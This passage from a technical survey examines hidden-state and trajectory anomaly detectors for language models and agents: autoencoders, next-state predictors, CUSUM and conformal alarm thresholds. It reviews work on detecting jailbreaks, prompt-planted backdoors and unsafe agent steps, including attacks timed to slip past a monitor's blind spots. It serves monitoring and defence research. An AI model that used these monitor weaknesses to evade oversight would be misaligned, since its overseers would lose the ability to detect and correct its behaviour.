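"Masking" has several meanings here. A padding mask makes attention and the loss ignore empty positions. A causal mask lets each position use only itself and earlier positions, which a live detector needs because later states don't exist yet. A reconstruction mask hides some real states and trains the network to predict them from the rest.

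The reconstruction mask hides the target so that the transformer can't copy it. A transformer normally keeps one vector per token. Without the mask, if those vectors are as wide as the input, each position can copy itself and the error is near zero for any text. With four of 16 tokens hidden per pass, four passes can score every token once. The alternative is a bottleneck, such as a single vector from which the decoder must rebuild the whole window.

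A masked hidden state may still be easy to reconstruct from the states after it, because the language model's attention has already copied information about each token into later states. In that case, a low reconstruction error is only weak evidence that the sequence was normal.

### What the bottleneck throws away

A 16-token window with 64 numbers per token has 1,024 numbers, which the encoder compresses into a 256-number code. A four-token window would have only 256 numbers, so the code would be no smaller than the input. Passing the LSTM's cell state to the decoder as well would double the size of the code. These counts are only a rough guide to compression, because a nonlinear network can pack several quantities into one number.

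A linear autoencoder makes the effect easy to calculate. If the encoder and decoder are both linear and training minimises squared error, the best solution keeps the top principal components of the joined-up windows, and the error is the residual described earlier for single states. Take the toy process used for sliding windows, with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring tokens, and compress four tokens into two numbers. The two components kept are roughly the window's level and its slope. An average normal window has an error of 0.08 per token, and these particular windows have the following errors:

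| States in the window | Mean squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.002 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.13 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 0.87 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.06 |

The second and third windows hold the same values in a different order, but their errors clearly differ. Rapid alternation is rare in this process, so the bottleneck lacks the capacity to encode it.

Reconstruction error misses the anomaly in the last row. Every state in that window is five standard deviations from normal, yet the window's error is below the average for normal windows because the code can represent a high constant level. The code is abnormal, however, with a Mahalanobis distance of 5.7 from the mean of normal codes, so a detector needs to score the code as well as the reconstruction error.

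*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) applies a similar method to robots, computing one Mahalanobis distance for prediction error and another for the model's internal estimate of how the robot is behaving.

With real hidden states, the network probably has to discard much of the information specific to each word, because neighbouring words differ and the language model could often have produced any of several words. It can more easily keep information that changes slowly, such as topic and style, but a plain average of the states also captures these.

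### Predicting the next state

A next-state predictor f receives the earlier states and its score is

e(t) = ‖ x(t) − f( x(1), …, x(t−1) ) ‖

An autoencoder's input includes the states it has to rebuild, so it needs a bottleneck or a mask to stop it from copying them. A next-state predictor needs neither, because its input doesn't include its target. It can also score each token as soon as that token's hidden state is available, while a window autoencoder has to wait for the window to fill.

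A next-state predictor can have high error even when nothing is wrong, because the next hidden state depends on which token the language model happened to pick. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, one leading to a state of 1 and the other to −1. The best prediction is 0, and the error is 1 every time. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) gives the general result for linear dynamics. If x(t+1) = F x(t) + ε, where ε is noise that can't be predicted from the past and has covariance Σ, the smallest possible mean squared error is the sum of the variances in Σ. Prediction error therefore tends to be higher in text that could continue in many ways, such as fiction, than in a recitation of the alphabet.

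One remedy is to divide each error by the predictor's estimate of that error. AWARE's predictor outputs a spread along with its prediction, and it also takes the robot's current action as input. In a language model, the token just chosen corresponds to the action, so a predictor could also take that token's embedding as input.

Once the tokens are fixed, the language model computes its hidden states deterministically. A predictor with enough information and capacity could in principle reproduce this computation and predict the hidden states for a jailbreak as accurately as those for a recipe. A next-state detector therefore works only to the extent that its predictor has learned the patterns of normal text without learning the model's full computation.

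A good predictor may also improve very little on a trivial one. For a process with variance 1, these are the mean squared errors of three predictions:

| Correlation between neighbours | Always predict the mean | Repeat the last state | Best linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.96 |

Using the last state as the prediction for the next one gives an error equal to the step size from the previous section. A learned predictor's error is close to this step size when neighbouring states are closely related, and close to the distance from the mean, a static measure, when they are barely related. Results for any next-state detector should therefore include both of these simple measures for comparison. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) makes a related adjustment for models that predict video frames. It divides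 its error measures by how far the internal representation typically moves in one step, so that tasks with more motion don't automatically look worse.

Predicting further ahead doesn't avoid the problem. In one of Hong's examples, each state is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise with variance 1. The best predictor's squared error is 1 for the next state, 4.29 for the eighth state ahead and 5.08 for the sixteenth. The process's total variance is 5.26, so sixteen states ahead the prediction is nearly the overall mean, and the error again mostly measures distance from the mean.

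Hong also proves that a constant representation gives zero prediction error even though it is useless for predicting tokens. Training the dimension-reducing step together with the predictor risks producing such a representation. Fixing the reduction first, for example with principal components, avoids this. Hong further shows that hidden states can change in directions that have no effect on the next token's probabilities. A large prediction error may come from those directions, so it doesn't prove that the model's output is about to change.

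### Linear predictors tested on text

Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, tested next-state prediction on hallucinations. They don't read the model that wrote the text. Instead, they run the finished text through a second model and use that model's final-layer states, which makes the method usable on closed models:

1. Reduce each token's state to 500 dimensions and append polynomial combinations of the most important ones.
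2. Using correct responses, find by least squares the matrix that best turns each expanded state into the next.
3. Fit a second matrix in the same way on hallucinated responses.
4. For a new response, compute both matrices' errors on the 500 dimensions, e_c(t) for the correct one and e_h(t) for the hallucinated one.

The score is

ΔE = √( Σₜ e_h(t)² ) − √( Σₜ e_c(t)² )

and a low value indicates a hallucination. Since the method needs examples of both kinds, it is a labelled classifier built from two predictors and not a detector of departures from normal.

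On 8,000 summaries from the HaluEval dataset, AUROC ranged from 0.877 with the smallest second model to 0.999 with Llama-3. Results were much weaker on FELM, a set of sentences about subjects such as science and maths. The best balanced accuracy on FELM, the average of the accuracies on correct and hallucinated sentences, was 68.4%, compared with 67.1% for GPT-4 as a judge. Wilson and Akrout report these accuracies at whichever threshold gave the highest value, so the figures are somewhat inflated.

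The near-perfect HaluEval result probably has little to do with whether the summaries are accurate. The correct summaries come from an existing news collection and ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated ones, so differences in writing style may be enough to tell them apart. The Llama-3 version also lets every token attend to later tokens, so the "current" state may already contain information about the next word.

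It is also unclear whether the method depends on the order of the states. Suppose the states in each class were independent draws, with a mean of 0 for correct responses and 1 for hallucinated ones. If the predictors include a constant term, the best predictor for each class always predicts that class's mean. The difference between their squared errors at a token with state x is then (x − 1)² − x² = 1 − 2x. This score is static, since it depends only on the current state, yet it would separate the classes well over enough tokens. Wilson and Akrout show that two principal directions of the states hardly distinguish the classes on their own, but this is a weak static baseline because their method uses 500. They don't test the method on shuffled states.

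Their transfer experiment also points towards a static component. Predictors fitted on the states of one second model had some success on those of another, for instance 63.0% balanced accuracy from Qwen3 to F2LLM on HaluEval. They note that even changing the order of the coordinates should make this kind of predictor fail. They suggest that the sizes of the principal directions may follow different patterns in correct and hallucinated text, a difference that doesn't depend on token order.

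*Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson, 2026) applies the method to safe and unsafe conversations, with separate predictors for prompts and responses. On BeaverTails, a set of human-written prompts with model replies, the best version had an F1 score of 0.800 overall and 0.867 on texts of at least 150 tokens. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe examples caught). Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson take the higher score on longer texts as evidence that longer trajectories carry more information.

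But the published F1, recall and accuracy figures imply that unsafe examples were also more common among the long texts, at about 68% against about 55% for the whole test set. Labelling every example unsafe would therefore give an F1 of about 0.71 overall and 0.81 on the long texts, a larger rise than the method's. Using the prompts alone scored 0.834 on the long texts, so much of the information was available before the model had written anything.

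### Ways to fail, and a check for each

The autoencoder may rebuild anomalies too well, as with the window of fives. One check is to corrupt normal windows, by scaling the states up or swapping in a passage from another response, and see whether the error rises. Another is to train a linear autoencoder on the same windows. If it detects as much as the LSTM, the LSTM's added complexity isn't improving detection, and the linear autoencoder's components can be inspected directly.

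Dimensions with large normal errors can hide anomalies in other dimensions. Suppose the normal error has a standard deviation of 2 in one dimension and 0.1 in another. An anomaly that produces an error of 0.5 in the second dimension is five standard deviations from normal there, but it adds only 0.25 to a sum of squares that has a standard deviation of about 5.7 across normal examples. Listing each dimension's contribution to the total can reveal this problem. *Deep Multi-Task Learning for Anomalous Driving Detection* (2019) addresses it by fitting a normal distribution to an LSTM autoencoder's errors on the training data and scoring new errors by Mahalanobis distance. Errors on held-out normal responses are safer to fit, because a network usually reconstructs its training examples better than new ones.

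Rare but harmless text also raises the error. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found this with a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs one token's activations at a time. Reconstruction got worse as the text got further from familiar material. The paper also scored text by combining reconstruction error with spurious features. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring text improved the model most, as one would expect if the score marks what the model hasn't yet learned. A detector of this kind therefore needs to be tested on harmless text from subjects, languages and formats missing from its reference set.

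Results from robotics suggest how large the effect can be. *TMT* (2026) compares detectors for backdoors in vision-language-action policies, models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In tests of one backdoor, three anomaly detectors rejected 3% to 12% of harmless runs when their reference data covered all ten tasks. When the data covered only three tasks, they rejected 37% to 43% of harmless runs on the other seven.

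The anomaly may also lie in dimensions that the reduction step removed before training, in which case no later stage can recover it. Mahalanobis distance probably lost useful information this way in the quirky-model experiments. To check for this, one can score the discarded part separately with the principal component residual. With a few labelled anomalies, one can also train one probe on the full states and another on the reduced states, then compare their performance.

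Finally, scores can depend on length. A fixed-size code has to hold more information as the sequence grows, so long normal responses can look anomalous. Padding can make short responses score too low. If a response has 20 real tokens with an error of 1 each and 80 padded positions with an error of 0, averaging without the padding mask gives 0.2 instead of 1. Plotting the error of normal responses against their length reveals both problems.

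None of these checks isolates the effect of reading several tokens together, which requires a comparison with a per-token autoencoder of equal size. For the LSTM pair above, a per-token network with hidden layers of 4,159 units and a 16-number code has almost exactly as many parameters and compresses each token by the same factor of four. Averaging its errors over the same 16 tokens makes the comparison fair. The per-token network could well do better. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports that, when trained with labels, an LSTM did worse than a network that reads one time step at a time on all six figures given for the robot policy OpenVLA.

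### Deep models and simple baselines on sensor data

General time-series research gives mixed evidence on whether deep sequence models detect anomalies better than simpler methods. Afifi and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.99 for an LSTM autoencoder on actuator temperatures and pressures, compared with 0.40 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.01 or less for statistical methods and clustering.

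Their labels undermine the comparison. They labelled a reading anomalous if it was more than three or four standard deviations above the normal mean. A simple threshold on the standardised reading would reproduce those labels perfectly, yet the paper reports an F1 of only 0.003 for the Z-score method, which applies such a threshold. The baseline must have used different settings from the labels. The test can't show that temporal patterns were needed, because each label depends only on the size of a single reading.

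Sánchez and colleagues have a related difficulty. They train on the first 85% of an engine's life and treat the last 10% as the faulty period, so any score that drifts upwards with age gets some credit, whether or not it detects a fault.

Two 2024 studies found problems like these across the field. In *Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, Sarfraz and colleagues argued that flawed measures and datasets had made progress look greater than it was. One common measure counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags a single point in it, so even random alarms can score well. They found that simple methods such as principal component reconstruction matched or beat elaborate neural networks, and that several of those networks had in effect learned linear functions.

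Liu and Paparrizos then built a cleaner benchmark, TSB-AD, with more than a thousand series and 40 detection methods. Simpler methods often did better there too. Principal component analysis on sliding windows, the linear autoencoder described above, was among the best for single-variable series. Neural networks were more competitive on series with several variables. Hidden states have thousands of variables, so the benchmark doesn't settle which would work better on them, but it gives good reason to include the linear version.

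### Trajectory Guard

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, uses a recurrent autoencoder on the behaviour of AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of steps such as searches and software calls. It reads embedded agent steps and not hidden states. A small sentence-embedding model turns the text of each step into 384 numbers, and a GRU compresses the sequence of steps into 128. Training combines two aims:

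Loss = contrastive loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

The contrastive part pulls the code of each task towards the code of its own plan and pushes it away from the codes of other tasks' plans. The reconstruction part trains the decoder to rebuild the steps.

Advani trained it on 5,752 good plans and had GPT-5 create anomalies by inserting one to three bad steps into other good plans. These are the results on the synthetic test set:

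| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Variational autoencoder, averaged steps | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| One-class support vector machine, averaged steps | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Isolation forest, averaged steps | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as judge | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o Mini as judge | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Trajectory Guard was about as accurate as the judges, but it took 32 milliseconds per plan on a graphics processor, while the judges took more than half a second.

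The static baselines are weak, however. The set has 1,000 good plans and 836 anomalous ones, so flagging every plan would give an F1 of 0.63, higher than two of the three baselines. All three average the steps first, which dilutes one bad step among several good ones. A fairer static baseline would score each step against the task and use the worst score. It might do well, since a step such as searching for apps to download during a phone-contract task looks out of place wherever it appears in the plan.

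Inserting steps also makes the anomalous plans longer than the originals, and the paper includes no baseline that uses length alone. The detector's F1 was lower on long plans, at 0.87 for those with more than ten steps compared with 0.96 for those with two to five, which Advani attributes to the fixed 128-number code.

Although the method is called an autoencoder, its contrastive loss contributed more than its reconstruction loss. On a balanced validation set, training with reconstruction alone gave an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.67 for flagging every plan. The contrastive loss alone gave 0.82, and the two together gave 0.92. Recall on two outside collections of real failures was 0.86 and 0.92, but those collections contained no normal plans, so they can't be used to measure the false-positive rate.

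### Tests on hidden states

No published study appears to have trained a recurrent or transformer autoencoder on the token-by-token hidden states of normal responses and then tested it on jailbreaks, backdoors, hallucinations or failed reasoning. The closest work defines the elements of the sequence differently.

*GAN Augmented Text Anomaly Detection with Sequences of Deep Statistics* (2019) trained an LSTM autoencoder on statistics from each layer of a text classifier and treated higher reconstruction error as a sign of unfamiliar text. Each sequence runs from layer to layer, so it contains only the information about token order that the statistics retain.

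The closest test is a method called OAT, from Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*. It does use a language model's hidden states and it trains only on successes, but it has one vector per agent step, made by combining the states of the tokens in that step. The aim is to find which steps caused a failed task:

1. Draw a smooth curve through the step vectors of a successful run.
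2. Train a small network that moves along the curve, updating an internal state according to the curve's direction and speed, and rebuilds each step's vector from that state.
3. For a failed run, score each step by the squared distance between its actual and rebuilt vectors.
4. Report the steps with the highest scores, or those above a threshold set on held-out successful runs.

The network also has a learned gate that can damp changes whose size or direction did not appear in training. This should help with unfamiliar tasks, but it could also damp some real anomalies.

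Trained on 100 successful runs, OAT beat prompted language models, including GPT-5, on F1 by 20% on tasks like those in training and by 7% on others, and it ran 200 to 5,000 times faster. This is good evidence that reconstruction error on hidden states can locate failures without labelled failures to train on. It doesn't show that the sequence of steps mattered, though. Showing that would require comparing OAT with an autoencoder that reconstructs each step separately. OAT as described also needs the completed run, because it expresses each step's position as a fraction of the total number of steps.

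*TMT*, the October 2026 work on robot policies, tests ten other detectors on internal states, observations or robot movements, but it doesn't supply the missing comparison because none of them is a recurrent or transformer sequence autoencoder. One of the ten, DeDe, uses reconstruction error, but on individual inputs. For the three backdoors tested, DeDe's AUROC was 0.85 to 0.96 when the reference data covered every task and 0.37 to 0.63 on new tasks.

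*TMT* combines two learned scores. The first measures how unusual the input tokens' vectors are, given the average vector from the robot's previous decision. The second measures the error of a small transformer that predicts how the vectors will change from one layer to the next. On a backdoor that makes the robot open its gripper, the first score detected every triggered run when the reference data covered all the tasks, but only 15.2% of triggered runs on new tasks. The second detected 72.0% and 73.6%, respectively.

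Predicting a change therefore held up far better on unfamiliar tasks than scoring the inputs did. However, this change is across layers, and *TMT* chooses which pair of layers to monitor after its first score has flagged a suspicious run and a further check has confirmed it. No one has tested whether predicting changes from token to token would hold up as well.

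## Setting an alarm on a running score

A detector that runs during generation computes a new score at every token, such as a distance, a step size or a reconstruction error. Each token is another chance for a false alarm, so a threshold that is strict enough for one token can be far too loose for a whole response.

The alarm rule also determines how much token order matters. Suppose a detector with static token scores stops the reply at the first score above a threshold. It flags exactly those responses whose maximum score exceeds the threshold, so order affects when the alarm comes but not whether it comes. A rule that accumulates evidence over neighbouring tokens is order-aware.

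### Many chances for a false alarm

Suppose 0.1% of normal tokens exceed the threshold and the scores are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a normal response of T tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ᵀ

If each token has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.5% in a 100-token response and 63% in a 1,000-token response. To keep that chance at 1% for 1,000 tokens, the rate per token has to be about 0.001%, or one in 100,000. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) makes the same calculation for responses of about 120 tokens and gets about 0.01% per token.

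Correlation between neighbouring tokens reduces the number of separate opportunities for a false alarm. If the score changed only once every ten tokens, a 1,000-token response would have 100 opportunities instead of 1,000, and the chance of at least one false alarm would fall from 63% to 9.5%. If the score never changed within a response, the chance would be 0.1%. The strict setting of 0.001% per token keeps the chance at or below 1% however the scores are correlated, because it can't exceed the sum of the chances for each token. When correlation is strong, this setting is stricter than necessary and misses anomalies that a looser one would catch.

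*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect in Kelp, a detector that reads hidden states, using a fixed threshold of 0.5. On Qwen3-8B's safe responses to one set of prompts, Kelp's false-positive rate was 2.6% when it evaluated only the completed response and 7.5% when a crossing at any token counted as an alarm. The rate rose in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.7 to 5.4 percentage points.

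Garg and colleagues' own detector largely avoids this increase. It estimates a risk q(t) at each token and combines the estimates into R(t) = 1 − (1 − q(1)) × … × (1 − q(t)). R(t) can never fall, so its final value is also its maximum, and training on that value accounts for every earlier check. The detector's false-positive rates during generation were within one percentage point of those for completed responses.

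### Calibrating on whole responses

Nobody needs to know the correlation to set a safe threshold. Conformal calibration, a general statistical method, measures the maximum score of whole normal responses instead:

1. Run the detector on n normal responses that played no part in its training.
2. Record the maximum score of each response.
3. Sort the maxima and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the target false-alarm rate per response.
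4. In use, raise an alarm at the first score above that value.

With 200 responses and a target of 1%, the position is 201 × 0.99 = 198.99, which rounds up to 199. The threshold is therefore the 199th smallest maximum, or the second largest. If a new normal response comes from the same source as the other 200, its maximum is equally likely to have any of the 201 ranks. The probability that it ranks in the top two, and so exceeds the threshold, is 2/201, or 0.995%. Correlation within a response doesn't affect this probability, because each response contributes only its maximum.

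The same threshold holds at every point in the response because a running maximum never falls. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) makes this point about a detector of AI-generated video. The method also works for a window average or any other running score, as long as the calibration records the maximum of that score.

The 0.995% figure is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn. For any particular set of 200 independent responses, there is a 40% chance that the true rate is above 1% and a 9% chance that it is above 2%. Being 95% confident that the true rate is at most 1% requires at least 299 responses, with the threshold set at the largest of their maxima.

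In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested thresholds with each kind of guarantee, using scores from separate models that check maths solutions or look for harmful text. A single threshold caught about as many failures as sequential tests that learn a distribution of scores for every step, and raised alarms earlier. The quality of the score made a large difference. At a false-alarm target of about 30%, monitors using a model trained to check maths caught over 90% of Mistral-7B's wrong solutions, while those using Mistral's own token probabilities caught about 50%.

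### When future traffic differs

The guarantee assumes that future normal responses are exchangeable with the calibration responses, meaning that shuffling the two sets together would not change their joint distribution. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that this assumption is hard to justify for a deployed model, because prompts change over time, users adapt to earlier answers and developers update the model. An update can shift the hidden states of normal responses, so the developer may have to refit the reference mean and covariance as well as the threshold.

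A new language can break the calibration, as in Feng and colleagues' Swahili test, and so can a smaller change, such as a different benchmark. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate in classifiers that judge images with text. For two ways of calibrating the scores, the false-positive rates averaged 5.1% and 6.0% on test data from the same benchmark, but 19.5% and 17.4% on a different one. These thresholds were not conformal, but conformal thresholds also assume that new data resemble the calibration data.

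Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all traffic. If 5% of normal responses are in one language and the detector flags 20% of those, it can still meet a 1% target as long as it flags no other normal responses. Long responses can also trigger more than their share of false alarms. On one of Garg and colleagues' two datasets, most of the false alarms from both detectors came from the longest fifth of safe responses.

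Xie suggests monitoring the scores for lasting changes and, if one appears, suspending the old guarantee until someone has recalibrated. Conformal guarantees also differ in which errors they limit. *Conf-Guard* (2026), which detects jailbreaks spread over several turns, calibrates on malicious conversations, so its guarantee limits missed attacks and not false alarms.

### Cumulative sums

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up moderate evidence that no single token would supply. Let z(t) be the token's score in standard deviations above the normal mean. The detector updates

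W(t) = max( 0, W(t−1) + z(t) − k )

starting from W(0) = 0, and raises an alarm when W(t) reaches a threshold h. Subtracting k pulls the sum down on normal tokens, and the floor at 0 stops a long normal stretch from building up credit that would delay a later alarm. The usual k is halfway between the normal mean and the mean one hopes to detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, that is 0.5.

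Here is a run with k = 0.5 and h = 4, in which the scores shift upwards from token 5:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z(t) | 0.2 | −0.6 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| W(t) | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

The alarm goes off at token 10, although no single score is above 2. The sum last equaled 0 at token 4, so the detector estimates that the change began at token 5.

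The highest value W reaches is the largest total of z(t) − k over any run of consecutive tokens, so a CUSUM works like a window whose length depends on the scores. The peak also depends on their order. If the same ten scores came as 1.8, −0.6, 1.2, −0.3, 2.0, 0.2, 1.4, 0.4, 1.1, 0.9, W would peak at 3.1 and raise no alarm. But reversing the whole response doesn't change the peak, just as it doesn't change path length.

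The next table compares a CUSUM with simpler rules on independent, normally distributed scores. Every rule has a threshold that gives one false alarm per 1,000 normal tokens on average. The last two columns give the average number of anomalous tokens before the alarm when scores shift upwards and stay there:

| Rule | Threshold | Shift of 1 SD | Shift of 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score above the threshold | 3.09 | 55 | 2.2 |
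| Three scores in a row above it | 1.26 | 25 | 3.3 |
| Mean of 8 tokens, moving 8 at a time | 0.85 | 13 | 6.3 |
| CUSUM with k = 0.5 | 5.07 | 10.5 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM is fastest for the small shift and close to fastest for the large one. The fixed window does well on small shifts but has to wait for the end of a block. A window that moved one token at a time would react sooner to a large shift. Requiring consecutive crossings, as TrajGuard does, filters out isolated spikes, but a single low score resets the count. With this threshold, that rule would never have raised an alarm in the ten-token run above.

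A CUSUM is worse than the single-score rule at detecting very short anomalies. One token at 5 standard deviations triggers the single-score rule but raises W by only 4.5, below the threshold of 5.07.

One false alarm per 1,000 tokens is still far too many for long responses. At one per 100,000, a 1,000-token response has about a 1% chance of a false alarm. Reaching that rate requires raising the CUSUM threshold to about 9.7, which only doubles the delay in detecting the small shift, to about 20 tokens. The single-score threshold has to rise to 4.26, and its delay grows to about 1,800 tokens.

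These figures assume independent scores. Correlation makes a CUSUM much less effective, because the CUSUM adds up a chance run of high scores just as it adds up a real shift. Neighbouring values of Itkin's learned hallucination score had a correlation of 0.94. Raising the CUSUM threshold by 1 lengthened the time between false alarms by about 4.5%, whereas with independent scores it would have multiplied that time by about 2.6. Calibrating on the highest W in whole normal responses still gives the right false-alarm rate, but the threshold may have to be so high that much of the speed advantage disappears.

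### Cumulative sums on real text

Itkin's experiments compare accumulation with single-token scores on 2,700 generated texts, 943 of which contain hallucinations. The detectors use 33 features per token, such as text statistics and token probabilities, and allow one false alarm per 100 normal tokens. For the hallucinations they caught, the average detection delay was 30.8 tokens with a linear score and a single-token threshold, and 17.9 with a nonlinear score. Adding a CUSUM to the nonlinear score cut the delay to 13.4 tokens, and a recurrent network with a CUSUM cut it to 11.5. Switching to the nonlinear score therefore shortened the delay by about 13 tokens, and adding accumulation shortened it by about 4.5 more.

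These delays cover only the hallucinations that the detectors caught. The recurrent network with a CUSUM caught 24% of all hallucinations, and no detector caught more than 40%, even at this high false-alarm rate. Counting each miss as a delay of however many tokens were left in the text raises the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens.

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) reports a larger benefit when looking for attack strings at the end of prompts. They measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, compared it with the typical level for the system prompt, and ran a CUSUM with k = 0. On Llama-2-7B, this entropy CUSUM had an F1 score of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best fixed window of token improbability. A CUSUM of token improbability scored 0.87. On Vicuna-7B, the best window was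 a single token, which had almost the same F1 as the entropy CUSUM and a higher AUROC.

An attack string is a sustained change with a clear start, which is what a CUSUM detects best. Prompt length could also explain part of the advantage. With k = 0, nothing pulls the sum down on normal tokens, so its maximum tends to be higher for longer prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the attacks and harmless prompts on perplexity but not on length.

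### Calibrated e-CUSUM

Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, start from a statistic with a stronger guarantee. Their alarm score a(t) lies between 0 and 1 and combines verbatim repetition with sudden rises in entropy. They choose a normal level μ₀ and a constant λ between 0 and 1, and multiply:

E(n) = [1 + λ(a(1) − μ₀)] × … × [1 + λ(a(n) − μ₀)]

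E(n) behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at every token that the score will be above μ₀. If the expected score is never above μ₀, the bets are never favourable, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 20. With λ = 0.5 and μ₀ = 0.41, a token that scores 0.8 multiplies the wealth by 1.195, so 17 such tokens in a row would trigger an alarm. *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) uses the same kind of statistic, called an e-process, because one can check it after every token without raising the error rate.

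The detector that Ettifouri and colleagues actually use puts the logarithm of each factor into a CUSUM:

S(n) = max( 0, S(n−1) + log[1 + λ(a(n) − μ₀)] )

The floor at 0 erases any decrease that would take the running score below 0, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. Its guarantee covers only the raw product E(n), and only if the expected score at each token, given everything before it, is at most μ₀. Ettifouri and colleagues set μ₀ to 0.41, the 90th percentile of token scores in correct, completed solutions. This doesn't ensure that the condition holds, because a normal solution that has just repeated a phrase may well have an expected score above μ₀ at the next token.

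They acknowledge this and report measured rates instead. On 100 school-level maths problems, with a small reasoning model compressed to 4 bits per weight, the false-alarm rate was about 20%, compared with a nominal 5%. Of the solutions, 38% were bad, and the detector had a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.46. Calibration still mattered a great deal. With an earlier μ₀ of 0.15, the detector flagged 93% to 95% of all solutions. Conformal calibration on the highest S(n) of each normal solution would avoid the condition on expected scores, but it would assume that future solutions resemble past ones.

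### STAR

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, use a CUSUM to catch backdoors that an attacker plants in the prompt, without changing the model. For example, the prompt might include worked examples in which a trigger phrase leads the model to multiply the correct answer by 2.1. The resulting reasoning is likely given that prompt but unlikely without it. After the response is complete, STAR runs it through the model again without the prompt and computes, for each token,

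s(t) = log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens) − log P(token | earlier tokens only)

It then runs a CUSUM on s(t) with k = 2.0 and a threshold of 8.5, ignoring the first ten tokens because probabilities computed without the prompt are unstable there. A token that the prompt makes 148 times more likely has s(t) = 5 and adds 3 to the sum, so three in a row are enough to trigger an alarm.

On Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the AUROC was at least 0.988 for all three attacks on all five sets of questions. But the fixed threshold of 8.5 didn't suit every setting. For one attack on Qwen3 8B, it gave an F1 of only 0.61 despite an AUROC of 0.9997. Results for larger models were less consistent. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a published AUROC of 0.9975 is mathematically incompatible with the 41% recall at a 5% false-positive rate reported beside it.

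Using only single-token values instead of the CUSUM lowered AUROC on commonsense questions from 0.995 to 0.787 for Llama-3 8B and from 1.000 to 0.928 for Qwen3 8B. On two of the five sets, it made almost no difference. This is decent evidence that accumulating values across tokens helps, but not that their order matters, since Park and colleagues don't compare the CUSUM with a total of the same values that ignores order.

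Park and colleagues also tested attacks that begin the faulty reasoning early, to exploit the ten ignored tokens. These attacks usually succeeded less often, which they take as a sign of robustness. But on a set of yes-or-no questions, the attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time on Qwen3 32B, where STAR's recall at a 5% false-positive rate was 25%. On the same questions, it succeeded 60% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where STAR's AUROC was 0.54, close to chance.

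STAR monitors output probabilities, and e-CUSUM monitors entropy and repetition. Neither monitors hidden states, so their results can't show how well a cumulative sum would work on a hidden-state score.

### Rare harm and second checks

Even a well-calibrated alarm is usually wrong when harm is rare. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 is harmful and a detector catches 90% of harmful responses. Among a million responses, 100 are harmful and it catches 90. Its precision depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate:

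| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |

Conformal calibration needs at least 9,999 normal responses to set a threshold for a target false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting uses a few hundred clean examples, which is too few for a threshold that strict.

Some hidden-state probes trained with labels do reach such low rates. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, describes a probe that judges a response by its highest token score. Over five sets of harmless prompts, it flagged an average of 0.01% of responses on one model and 0.04% on another. If it also caught 90% of harmful responses, its precision in the example would be 47% on the first model and 18% on the second. But those prompts were mostly about maths, programming and general knowledge, and harmless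 questions that sound dangerous would probably cause more false alarms.

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to check flagged responses a second time. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector in the example sends 10,089 of the million responses to a slower judge, such as the language model that TrajGuard calls. If the judge confirms 90% of the harmful responses it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, 81 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, and precision rises from 0.9% to 45%. But the judge receives the harmless responses that looked most suspicious, so it may make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic. If it wrongly confirms 10% of them, precision is only 7.5%. The judge also can't recover the ten harmful responses that the detector never flagged.

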